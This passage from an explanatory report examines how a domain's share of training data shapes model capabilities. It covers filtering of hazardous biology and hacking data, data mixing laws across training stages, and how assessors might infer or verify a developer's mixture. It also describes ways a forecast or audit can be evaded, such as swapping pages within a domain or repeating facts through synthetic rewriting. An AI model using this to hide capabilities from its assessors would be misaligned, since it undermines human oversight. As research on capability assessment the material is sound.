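The largest filtered models also scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford could not run this test on smaller models because even the unfiltered ones scored too low for filtering to make a measurable difference.

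Filters never catch everything, and a model can still learn from the text they miss. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, picked up some basic French from short French phrases in English documents. If hazardous text makes up 0.5 percent of the data and a filter catches 95 percent of it, about 0.025 percent remains. Because the critical proportion falls as models grow, an amount too small to teach one model anything could be enough to teach a larger one. Rathi and Radford found that an inaccurate classifier can still work well in a larger training run if it is set to remove more text, but their largest model was far smaller than a frontier model.

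### Leaving viruses out of genome models

Developers of biological sequence models can exclude a domain more cleanly, because databases label genetic sequences by species. Evo 2 is trained on DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text. To reduce the risk of misuse, its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

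*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared predictions from the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. The average rank correlation across 16 datasets was only 0.034, so training on other genomes had given the model almost no ability to make these predictions directly. A protein model whose training data did not exclude these viruses did better, but it also differed from Evo 2 in architecture and data type, so the exclusion may not explain the whole difference.

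Wei and colleagues found that the model's internal representations still held some information relevant to these viruses, even though its direct predictions were poor. Later training can also sometimes restore excluded knowledge, so a low score applies only to the model as tested.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The best evidence on hacking comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training.

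According to the model's announcement, as summarized in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that hacking ability rose steadily as the company scaled up the later training. Moonshot traced the increase to security-related text in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both before releasing the model. It kept the general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), and said it did not want the release to extend the frontier of hacking capability.

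Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its internal test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, in a controlled environment and with three attempts at each task. The score for Kimi K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column shows the estimated success rate for a single attempt, assuming all tasks are equally hard and attempts are independent.

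| Model | Tasks solved | Estimated success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% | 54% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The released model still scored 48 points above Kimi K3, keeping about 83 percent of the unrestricted version's 57-point gain. Measured by estimated success per attempt, the released model kept about 72 percent of the gain. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from general training in coding and long tasks, with the security data adding a smaller amount.

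Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from K3, whose main pretraining run was already complete and presumably included security text from the web. The model may have learned how common software flaws work during that run, and better coding skills may then have helped it use that knowledge. Removing security text from all of pretraining might have lowered the score much more, so we can't conclude that ordinary code supplies three-quarters of a model's hacking ability.

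Moonshot removed the midtraining text and the reinforcement learning tasks together, so it's unclear from the comparison which mattered more. Maier concludes that offensive capability emerges from general training data, but the unrestricted version had also been trained on security tasks. The boundary of the domain is also uncertain, because finding a bug to fix it is an ordinary coding task that requires much of the same skill as finding one to exploit.

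Kimi K3 also scored low outside Moonshot's own test. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint evaluation, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. About three months later, Moonshot had a much more capable successor built on the same main pretraining run. An assessor who forecast hacking ability from that run's data mixture alone would have predicted no change.

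On the same internal test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another Chinese model with public weights, scored 85.7 percent. K3.1 Pro would have beaten it before the removal, but the released version did not.

### Facts and transferable skills

Filtering probably affects factual knowledge more than skills, because a model can rarely work out facts from other text. A model can't derive a drug's standard dose from an understanding of biology, so the dose has to appear in its training data. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, filtered models that still did well in biology scored no better than guessing on medical exams. Hacking depends more on skills that a model can practice on harmless material, such as reading unfamiliar code and working out why a program fails. In a data mixing law, such a skill would have a large cross-domain coefficient for code, while isolated facts would depend almost entirely on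 their own domain's share.

*Deep Ignorance* shows that models trained on filtered data can lack facts but still understand and use them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract with the answer. Filtering the training data is therefore less useful when a model can search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

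The breadth of the filter also seems to matter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes from the studies so far that filtering out entire fields of science or engineering can give lasting protection, but that filtering out a narrow scientific topic or examples of a simple tendency, such as toxic language, does not. A model can probably infer much of a narrow topic from the surrounding field, and producing toxic language takes very little specialized knowledge. The review lists as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from the harmless data left after filtering. The Kimi result suggests that they can at least grow from harmless data.

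An assessor who hears that a developer has removed a hazardous domain should therefore expect a larger drop on a test of virology facts than on a hacking test. How much larger is uncertain, because the experiments differ in more than the type of capability. The biology filters covered all of pretraining, while Moonshot's removal covered only later stages. The biology tests also mostly measured recall of facts, whereas the hacking test required a model to complete a task. Many real threats require both abilities. Someone trying to make a biological weapon, for instance, would need obscure facts as well as help with planning and solving problems, and filtering might remove only the facts.

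### Between zero and the usual share

No published study appears to have trained models on several known shares of hazardous text and fitted a curve to the results. Rathi and Radford come closest, using their harmless substitute. They trained models of 521 million parameters after removing between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens from the data. The Anthropic team also tried a range of filtering thresholds. Both studies plotted the loss of unwanted knowledge against the loss of useful knowledge, to find a filter that removed only the unwanted knowledge. Neither fitted a formula relating how much a model knows about a subject to that subject's share of the training data.

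Changing a filter's threshold also differs from changing a domain's share, because it changes the kind of text that remains as well as the amount. A light filter removes only the most obviously medical text, while a heavier one also removes borderline material and eventually ordinary prose.

Many curves fit equally well when results cover only two shares of the training data. Suppose that a model scores 25 percent on a virology test, the same as guessing, when virology makes up none of its training data, and 50 percent when it makes up 1 percent. If the score rises in a straight line, a share of half a percent gives 38 percent. If it rises with the square root of the share, half a percent gives 43 percent. If virology text has no effect below a critical proportion of 0.8 percent, half a percent gives 25 percent.

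The uncertainty is worse for increases beyond the usual share, which an assessor most needs to predict. If a developer triples the share from 1 to 3 percent, the straight line predicts a perfect score and the square root predicts 68 percent. A removal experiment can show that a domain matters, but it can't show which prediction is closer because it tests only lower shares.

A better experiment would keep a random fraction of the domain's text in each training run, such as none, a tenth, a third or all of it, and replace the rest with the same general text. This would change the share of specialized text without changing its type. To test shares above the usual one, researchers would have to add new documents or repeat existing ones. They could use medicine as a safe substitute for a hazardous domain, as Rathi and Radford did.

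Compute is the main obstacle to plotting how scores on difficult questions change with the share of specialized text in the training data. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² operations to train, more than three times as many as the largest test of the joint scaling law, and a curve would need several such models. Smaller models could show how the loss on specialized text changes with its share, but probably not how the scores change.

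## Do later training stages follow the same laws?

Data mixing laws still predict domain loss when a developer resumes training on a new mixture. Similar formulas did badly in a test on fine-tuning, and no published law appears to connect pretraining proportions with what a model can do after reinforcement learning. Almost every released model has gone through later stages like these, each with its own data. According to *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter Think model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, then went through midtraining, training on long documents, fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Mathematical web pages made up 2.6 percent of the pretraining mixture, but one collection of mathematics problems supplied a third of the fine-tuning examples, so no single list of proportions describes the model's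 data.

### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining starts from an already trained model instead of random parameters. The risk is forgetting: as the model learns from new text, its loss on the original text rises, unless the developer also replays enough of the original. Ye and colleagues used their exponential law to work out how much is enough. They took Pythia-70M, a small open model pretrained on the Pile, and trained it for another 10 billion tokens on four mixtures of the Pile and Python code. If *L₀* is the loss on the Pile before this extra training, the share of Pile text that keeps it unchanged is

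$$r = \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{L_0 - c}{k}$$

With invented constants *c* = 2.80, *k* = 0.60 and *t* = −3, and with *L₀* = 2.95, *r* is 46 percent, so Python could take up to 54 percent of the new tokens. When Ye and colleagues trained at the share their fitted law gave, loss on the Pile stayed about the same and loss on Python fell. They call this share the critical proportion, but it marks where forgetting begins, not where a model starts to learn. *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) uses a power law instead of an exponential to look for a similar share.

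Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, added model size and the number of new tokens:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r+\epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

Here *r* is the new domain's share and *D* is the number of tokens in the continued run. Because of the factor *r^η*, extra tokens lower the domain loss more when a larger share of them comes from the domain. The constant *ε* keeps the last term finite when the share is zero. Changing the share has the same effect at every model size, as in the additive law for pretraining.

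They fitted the law to models of 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, with nine shares from 0 to 100 percent and six domains, including chemistry and medicine. For domain loss, R-squared averaged 0.98, and the Huber loss, an error measure that gives outliers less weight than squared error does, was 0.016. When they left out one model size and predicted it from the other two, R-squared was 0.95. Like BiMix's scores, these are inflated because they include the ordinary fall in loss during training.

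A variant of the law from Que and colleagues could be useful to an assessor. It describes each domain by a single number, calculated from the model's initial loss on that domain and how fast the loss falls in a short training run. After fitting the law to four domains, they could predict the other two with about 1 percent of the usual training compute.

Later work has found that the starting model affects the results of further training. Goffinet, Bergsma and colleagues (2025), in *PTPP-Aware Adaptation Scaling Laws*, included the length of the original pretraining as a variable in their scaling law. They adapted English-Arabic models to French, fitted the law to models pretrained on 15 and 31 tokens per parameter, and predicted the French loss of models pretrained on 279. Their law predicted loss more accurately than a version of the D-CPT law that ignores earlier training. A forecaster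 therefore can't use a separate mixing law for a later stage without accounting for the training before it.

*Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) predicts the whole loss curve, not just its end point. It separates the effect of the falling learning rate from the effect of the change in data. The effect of the data change was the same at every model size tested, which agrees with the additive law but not with Li and colleagues' capacity-aware law, in which that effect shrinks as models grow.

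A little replay goes a long way. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), the amount of forgetting is proportional to

$$\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}$$

where *D* is the amount of fine-tuning data and *p* the share of pretraining text mixed back in. For Wikipedia, where replay helped less than elsewhere, *B* was about 287. A share of 1 percent then reduces forgetting as much as making the model 3.9 times larger would. It hardly affects the loss on the new domain, which means that a developer can specialize a model heavily without an obvious loss of general ability to give it away.

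### How far midtraining moved Olmo 3

Olmo 3's midtraining stage used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores on groups of benchmarks at the end of each stage.

| Stage completed | Total tokens so far | Mathematics | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 | 64.0 |
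| Midtraining | 6.0 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 | 67.2 |
| Long documents | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 | 66.4 |

Midtraining accounts for 0.1 trillion of the 6.0 trillion tokens, or about 1.7 percent. During midtraining, the mathematics score rose by 36 points, more than it had reached in all of pretraining. The code score rose by 12 points, and the score on science questions by only 3. In the 32-billion-parameter model, a single midtraining run of the same length raised the mathematics score by 17 to 18 points, from a higher starting score.

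Developers usually lower the learning rate during midtraining, which can raise scores by itself. But the Olmo team's 100-billion-token midtraining experiments with deliberately lopsided mixtures show how much scores also depend on the data.

| Midtraining mixture | Mathematics | Code | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 |
| Extra mathematics, code and reasoning data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 |
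| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 |

The first two mixtures differ by 33 points in mathematics after equally long runs. Some of that gap may come from familiarity with the style of the tests, because the team picked the data to improve performance on such benchmarks. It removed the test questions it could find.

Averaging over both stages would hide nearly all of this. A domain that takes up 20 percent of midtraining but is absent from pretraining makes up 0.33 percent of all tokens. An assessor who put 0.33 percent into a pretraining law would forecast a tiny effect.

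Good pretraining proportions may not suit midtraining either. The Olmo team tried the web text proportions it had optimized for pretraining in midtraining, but they did no better than natural proportions, so it dropped them. Instead, it tested individual datasets in short midtraining runs of 5 or 10 billion tokens. In one such run, adding reasoning data raised the HumanEval programming score from 7.9 to 19.5. Short runs like these give midtraining an advantage for forecasting, because a developer can test a mixture on the large model itself instead of extrapolating from a small one. *MergeMix* (2026) searches for a mixture with even less compute by using merged models as proxies, as DeMix does.

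### Fine-tuning mixtures

The evidence on fine-tuning is thinner and less encouraging. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) fitted linear and quadratic formulas to the accuracy of models fine-tuned on combinations of seven sources. It recorded the formulas' predictions, then trained 54 models to compare an even mixture with a more selective one in eight settings. The linear formula predicted that the selective mixture would lower accuracy in all eight, and the quadratic formula in seven. But the selective mixture raised accuracy in six of the eight settings, by up to 13.8 points.

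The likely reason is that accuracy had generally risen with the number of sources in the trial runs, and every selective mixture had fewer sources than the even one. The Olmo team was similarly surprised to find that adding more code prompts in preference tuning lowered scores on code.

### The same reinforcement learning after different pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, come closest to testing whether the pretraining mixture predicts the later gain. They generated arithmetic word problems that share the same logic but differ in setting, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and pretrained 100-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of them. One setting appeared in problems of 2 to 20 steps. The other appeared only in 2-step problems, and its share of the pretraining data varied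 from run to run. Every model then got the same reinforcement learning, on 200,000 problems drawn equally from both settings.

When the rarer setting made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve its harder problems. With 1 percent it succeeded, even on problems of 20 steps. The gain was as much as 60 points in pass@128, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. This resembles the critical proportions in the biography experiments, but here the small share only had to give reinforcement learning something to build on, rather than teach the skill itself. The threshold could be anywhere between 0.1 and 1 percent, and it may well be lower for larger models.

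Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, fitted a law across the two stages, though for one kind of data. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them, and applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, in 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning. The law is

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

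Here *R* is the share of puzzles solved on the first try, *L* is the pretraining loss, *T* is the number of pretraining tokens and *C* is the compute used for reinforcement learning. The function *f* gives the value of *R* at a reference amount of compute, *C*_ref, and *g* is the number of percentage points *R* gains with each tenfold increase in *C*. If *f* is 40 percent and *g* is 8 points, raising *C* to ten times *C*_ref gives an *R* of 48 percent.

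Pretraining loss predicted the final score well, and it predicted better after more reinforcement learning. The absolute rank correlation between the two rose from 0.93 at the smallest reference amount of reinforcement learning to 0.99 at the largest, which suggests that reinforcement learning did not erase differences in pretraining. Models that had seen more tokens also improved faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text.

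However, none of these runs varied the mixture. The chess models' losses were far apart because their pretraining compute varied a thousandfold. Two mixtures in runs of equal size would usually give much closer losses. Changing the data can also change the test scores that models reach at a given loss, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in models that had not yet had any reinforcement learning.

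Midtraining data also affects the gain from reinforcement learning. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports an average pass@64 of 44.2 percent after reinforcement learning alone and 48.1 percent after midtraining followed by reinforcement learning. The second model had an extra stage of training, but Zhang and colleagues held total compute fixed and still found that a combination of the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on their hardest problems. They also cite experiments with Llama models, which usually respond poorly to reinforcement learning but came close to the stronger Qwen models after midtraining on structured reasoning. *OctoThinker* (2025) varied the ingredients of such midtraining one at a time, including the quality of the mathematical web pages and the presence of question-and-answer data.

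A model's final accuracy is easier to predict than its gain from later training. Suppose one base model goes from 20 to 60 percent and another from 40 to 70. The second finishes ahead but gains less. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found this pattern for individual problems. How often the base model solved a problem predicted its accuracy on that problem after reinforcement learning, but only weakly predicted the improvement. Even combined, the signals available beforehand accounted for only 28 to 41 percent of the explainable variation in gains, depending on the base model. Independent runs tended to improve on the same problems, so the gains weren't random. A model that another group had already trained was a better guide to the gains than any measurement of the base model.

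### How much pretraining proportions still matter

On one reading of this evidence, the early mixture determines what later stages can bring out. Zhang and colleagues' failures at 0.1 percent support this, as does *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which found that a base model's pass@k indicates whether reinforcement learning will work. Early data can also have effects that tests miss. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed music text into pretraining and then trained the models on more of it. The share in pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music after this second stage. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure retained more about music. Two models could therefore score equally well on an assessor's test of hazardous knowledge, but differ after a user fine-tunes them on something else.

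The opposing view is that later stages now add so much that pretraining proportions explain little of the final capability. Olmo 3's midtraining and the jump in Kimi's hacking score without a new pretraining run are both strong evidence for this. Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from 5 to 32 percent for their 20-million-parameter model. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also brought out correct moves that the fine-tuned model had given less than a 5 percent probability.

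These positions are partly compatible, because a domain may need a minimum share of the pretraining data for later training to work. Above that minimum, the later data largely determines how good the model gets. Pretraining proportions would then poorly predict the differences between two frontier models that both meet the minimum. Midtraining can also supply what pretraining lacked, so a low share in the main run doesn't by itself rule out a capability.

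The balance probably also depends on the capability. The table covers the last training stages of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. The final column comes from extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions (IFBench) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
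| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

Skills that the team could reward improved a great deal, while factual recall barely changed or got worse. The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, instruction following and chat, so there was little reason to expect better recall. Still, the pattern fits the filtering results, and pretraining and midtraining proportions probably predict a model's factual knowledge better than its skills.

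### Measurements for a law across stages

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues suggest future work on designs that take the whole training pipeline into account. One possible forecast would extend Shen and colleagues' law by making both its loss *L* and its rate of improvement *g* depend on the pretraining and midtraining mixtures. Researchers would then have to measure whether the effects of the two mixtures add up or depend on each other.

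A small version of the experiment could cross three pretraining mixtures with three midtraining mixtures. Each pretrained model would be the starting point for three midtraining runs, so the experiment would need only three pretraining runs, nine midtraining runs, and nine identical reinforcement learning runs. After each stage, the researchers would record the model's pass@k and its domain loss on the same held-out text. They would also measure scores at several points during reinforcement learning. If tripling a domain's share in pretraining adds 5 points after one midtraining mixture and 20 after another, separate laws for each stage can't simply be added together. The researchers could test the best-fitting formula by fitting it to eight of the nine combinations and predicting the ninth.

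Timing has to be tested separately, because the total number of tokens from a domain doesn't determine the result. In the music experiment, with total exposure held fixed, moving more of it into pretraining raised the loss right after post-training but lowered it after the later fine-tuning. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) has a suitable design. It keeps a fixed set of 200,000 reasoning puzzles and varies whether they are used in pretraining, midtraining or reinforcement learning. For a hazardous capability, the models would also have to be large enough to succeed occasionally before reinforcement learning begins, since a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from.

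## Could an assessor learn the mixture and forecast from it?

An assessor can't learn a mixture precisely enough from public information to forecast from it, but could make a rough forecast with the developer's help. The main disclosure rules in Europe and California don't require developers to publish usable proportions, and methods for inferring them from outside work only for a few broad domains. A developer that has trained proxy models to choose its own mixture already has most of what an assessor would need to make a forecast.

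### What developers have to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template. Developers list their main public datasets and the websites they scraped most heavily, and name any models on the market that generated synthetic data for them. For the total amount of text, they tick one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle box covers a ten-thousandfold range. The notice states that developers need not disclose the exact mix of sources.

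One summary may also cover several models if its contents would be identical for each. In the earlier example, the June model had three times the March model's share of biomedical papers. If the developer tripled that share by sampling the same papers more often, the datasets, websites and size range would stay the same, and one summary could cover both models.

The obligation has applied to new models since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. More may have appeared since enforcement began.

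Developers can also sign the EU's voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The documentation form in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (2025) has fields for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens, each to two significant figures, which are the *N* and *D* of the standard scaling law. On the mixture, it has a field only for a general description of the data, such as its domains and languages, in about 200 words. Developers give these details to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, only when it requests them. Unlike an independent assessor, the AI Office can also demand further information that it needs for its work, which might include proportions.

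California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to post high-level summaries of their training datasets that cover 12 kinds of information, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). Such a summary is unlikely to show that a domain's share has tripled, let alone give proportions fine enough to fit a mixing law. xAI sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the advocacy group CAIDP expected a ruling later in the year. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

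### Reading the mixture from the tokenizer

Developers often publish the tokenizer even when they keep the model closed, so that customers can estimate their costs. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a tokenizer carries information about the text it was trained on. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring tokens into a new token. The order of the merges therefore shows which pairs were most common in that text. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which suggests that the text included a lot of code.

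To see how an order can reveal a proportion, suppose that "t" and "h" occur together 30 times in every 1,000 bytes of English and 10 times in every 1,000 bytes of code. Two spaces occur together 2 times in English and 50 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the two spaces first, that pair must have been at least as common in the mixture. With *c* as the share of code,

$$50c + 2(1-c) \ge 10c + 30(1-c)$$

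so code made up at least 41 percent of the text. A merge that favors English sets an upper limit in the same way, and thousands of merges together leave little room for error. Hayase and colleagues had only samples of each kind of text, so the inequalities conflicted slightly. They used linear programming, a standard optimization method, to find the proportions that violated the inequalities least.

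In tests on tokenizers trained on known mixtures of five categories, the method's squared errors correspond to a typical error of about 0.02 percentage points for natural languages, 0.06 for programming languages and 1.3 for broad domains such as books and web pages. Random guessing was off by about 20 points. An error of 1.3 points is small compared with the share of web text but larger than the entire share of many specialized domains.

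A bigger limitation is that developers can train the tokenizer and the model on different mixtures. Hayase and colleagues estimated that 63 percent of the text used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer was code, but the share in the model's pretraining data may have been different. Developers also reuse tokenizers. For example, Llama 3's first 100,000 merges are copied from GPT-3.5's. If the March and June models share a tokenizer, the method gives the same estimate for both, so the assessor can't tell how the mixture changed.

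### Inferring the mixture from what a model writes

A model trained on a lot of code tends to produce a lot of code when it starts from an almost empty prompt. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) tested this on models trained on SlimPajama. The researchers gave each model one random token, let it continue, and classified 2,048 of the resulting texts by source. The proportions roughly matched the training mixture for most of the seven sources.

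Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, added a correction for the classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90 percent of code as code, but also labels 5 percent of web text as code. If it labels 22 percent of a model's output as code, the true share *c* satisfies

$$0.90c + 0.05(1-c) = 0.22$$

which gives 20 percent. The correction works well when domains are easy to tell apart. If the classifier labeled 55 percent of C++ files and 45 percent of C files as C++, an error of one point in the observed share would move the estimate by ten points.

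Luo and colleagues' estimates were less accurate when there were more domains. They scored each estimate by its overlap with the true mixture, with 100 percent being an exact match. With six broad domains, the overlap was 94 to 95 percent for three of four models and 79 percent for the fourth. It fell to 62 to 66 percent with 17 domains from the Pile, and to 30 percent with 87 programming languages.

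Overlap can be high even when errors in small domains are large. Luo and colleagues finalized their method on earlier OLMo models and then applied it to Olmo 3.

| Domain | Actual share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.88% | 75.37% |
| Books | 12.60% | 3.44% |
| Code | 7.06% | 12.38% |
| Stack Exchange | 2.60% | 0.40% |
| arXiv papers | 0.82% | 0.09% |
| Wikipedia | 0.04% | 8.31% |

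The overlap is 86.4 percent, mostly because web pages dominate. But the estimate for arXiv is about nine times too low, and the one for Wikipedia is about 200 times too high. Assuming that Olmo 3 used the same mixture as the first OLMo model would have given an overlap of 87.6 percent. Some of the error may come from the labels, because the "books" are probably Olmo 3's academic PDFs, which a classifier trained on ordinary books could easily miss.

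In a test closer to an assessor's problem, Luo and colleagues replaced 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training text for small GPT-2 models with toxic text, then estimated the toxic shares as 7.9, 12.0 and 22.7 percent. These estimates are 2 to 3 points too high, and an error that large would hide a hazardous domain that made up 0.1 percent of the data. But the estimates are in the right order, and subtracting one from another removes most of the shared error, so a comparison between two models may be more reliable than an estimate for either one.

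Luo and colleagues warn that extensive post-training can distort what a model writes, so the method may fail on the finished chatbots that outsiders can usually access. It can also find only the domains that the classifier can label. The results also depend on the prompt. For one OLMo model, the overlap fell from 94 to 23 percent when the team replaced neutral prompts with ones that asked for explanatory writing.

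### Running a mixing law backward

In their survey of data mixing, Chen and colleagues list inverse data mixing as a direction for future research. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models*, had already proposed a way to do it with Ye and colleagues' exponential law. If the constants and the losses are known, only the shares are missing:

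$$\sum_j t_{ij}\,r_j = \ln\frac{L_i - c_i}{k_i}$$

There is one such equation for each domain, so a forecaster can solve them together for the shares *rⱼ*.

To get the losses without access to the model's probabilities, Liang and colleagues assume that a domain's share of the model's output equals *e* raised to the power −*Lᵢ*. This is doubtful because the shares must add up to one, but if there were only two domains, each with a loss of 2, their shares would be 0.135 each and add up to only 0.27. The experiment didn't test the assumption, because nobody had fitted the constants for the model they chose, MAP-NEO 7B. Instead, they classified 100,000 of its texts and used the raw proportions. These were accurate for Common Crawl and code, which made up much of the data, but inaccurate for the other domains.

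An assessor who can see the model's probabilities could measure the losses directly. In the invented code example, where the loss is 1.0 + 1.2*e*^(−1.5*r*), a measured loss of 1.89 implies a share of 20 percent. If the law is off by 1.2 percent, the share could be anywhere from 18 to 22 percent, which is precise enough to notice a doubling. But if the true share is 1 percent, the same error in the law means the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 2.5 percent. The estimated share is off by less than two percentage points in both cases, but that can be more than a small domain's whole share.

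### Checking a developer's claim

Checking a stated mixture is easier than discovering an unknown one. Luo and colleagues describe a method by Yao Tong and others that combines many guesses about individual documents to estimate how much of a particular dataset a model trained on. The assessor needs a copy of the dataset. When Luo and colleagues adapted the method to estimate whole mixtures, its estimates overlapped with the true mixtures by only 25 to 53 percent, but Tong and colleagues did not design it for that task.

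With the developer's cooperation, an assessor could also check the training run. The developer would record a digital fingerprint of every batch of data and save regular checkpoints. The assessor would then pick a stretch of training at random, confirm that the stored data matches the fingerprints, rerun the stretch, and see whether it reproduces the next checkpoint. Small differences between computer chips make an exact match unlikely, so the assessor and developer would have to agree on a tolerance. A spot check could also miss hazardous text that the developer used only briefly. The proxy models are much easier to check, because an assessor could retrain a few of them from start to finish.

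### A forecast made with the developer

Suppose a developer has trained a set of proxies to choose its mixture, and the assessor has several sets of questions about hazardous subjects. They could proceed as follows:

1. The developer gives the assessor the proxies and the proportions it used to train each one.
2. The assessor measures each proxy's bits per byte on the correct answers in each hazard test set.
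3. The assessor fits a separate mixing law to each test set and checks it on proxies left out of the fit.
4. Before a new training run, the developer states the planned mixture. The assessor predicts how far the loss on each test set will move from that of the last model it tested in full.
5. If the predicted shift is larger than a limit they agreed in advance, the assessor repeats the full tests.

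The first three steps copy what Chen and colleagues did with harmless tasks in *Olmix*. Scoring small proxies like theirs on a few more test sets would take little compute.

An assessor could fit the mixing law without knowing what the domains are, so secrecy is less of an obstacle than it first seems. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes xAI's claim that even high-level summaries of training data expose trade secrets. A developer with that concern could call the domains 1 to 24 and send only numbers, while the assessor kept its questions private so that nobody could train on them. But an assessor who doesn't know the domains' names can't judge whether they are suitable.

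That judgment matters because the law can't detect a swap of pages within a domain. Dividing the corpus by topic helps, but hazardous passages may still be scattered through forums, textbooks and code repositories. The developer could run a classifier over every source and report the total. Suppose that 0.02 percent of web text and 0.5 percent of academic text is hazardous, and that the mixture is 80 percent web pages, 10 percent academic papers and 10 percent harmless material. The hazardous share is then

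$$0.80 \times 0.02\% + 0.10 \times 0.5\% = 0.066\%$$

Tripling the papers at the expense of web pages raises it to 0.162 percent, about two and a half times as much. But when text is this rare, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of harmless documents would produce more false alarms than real finds. People would need to check a sample of the flagged text to correct the figure.

Synthetic data causes a different problem, because rewriting a domain's text can repeat each fact more often without changing the domain's share. The EU template covers the names of models that generated synthetic data, but not the use of AI to clean or enrich existing data. In the procedure above, the safest rule is to treat every new synthetic dataset as a new domain and train more proxies that include it. Until the developer has done so, the assessor should assume that the forecast doesn't apply.

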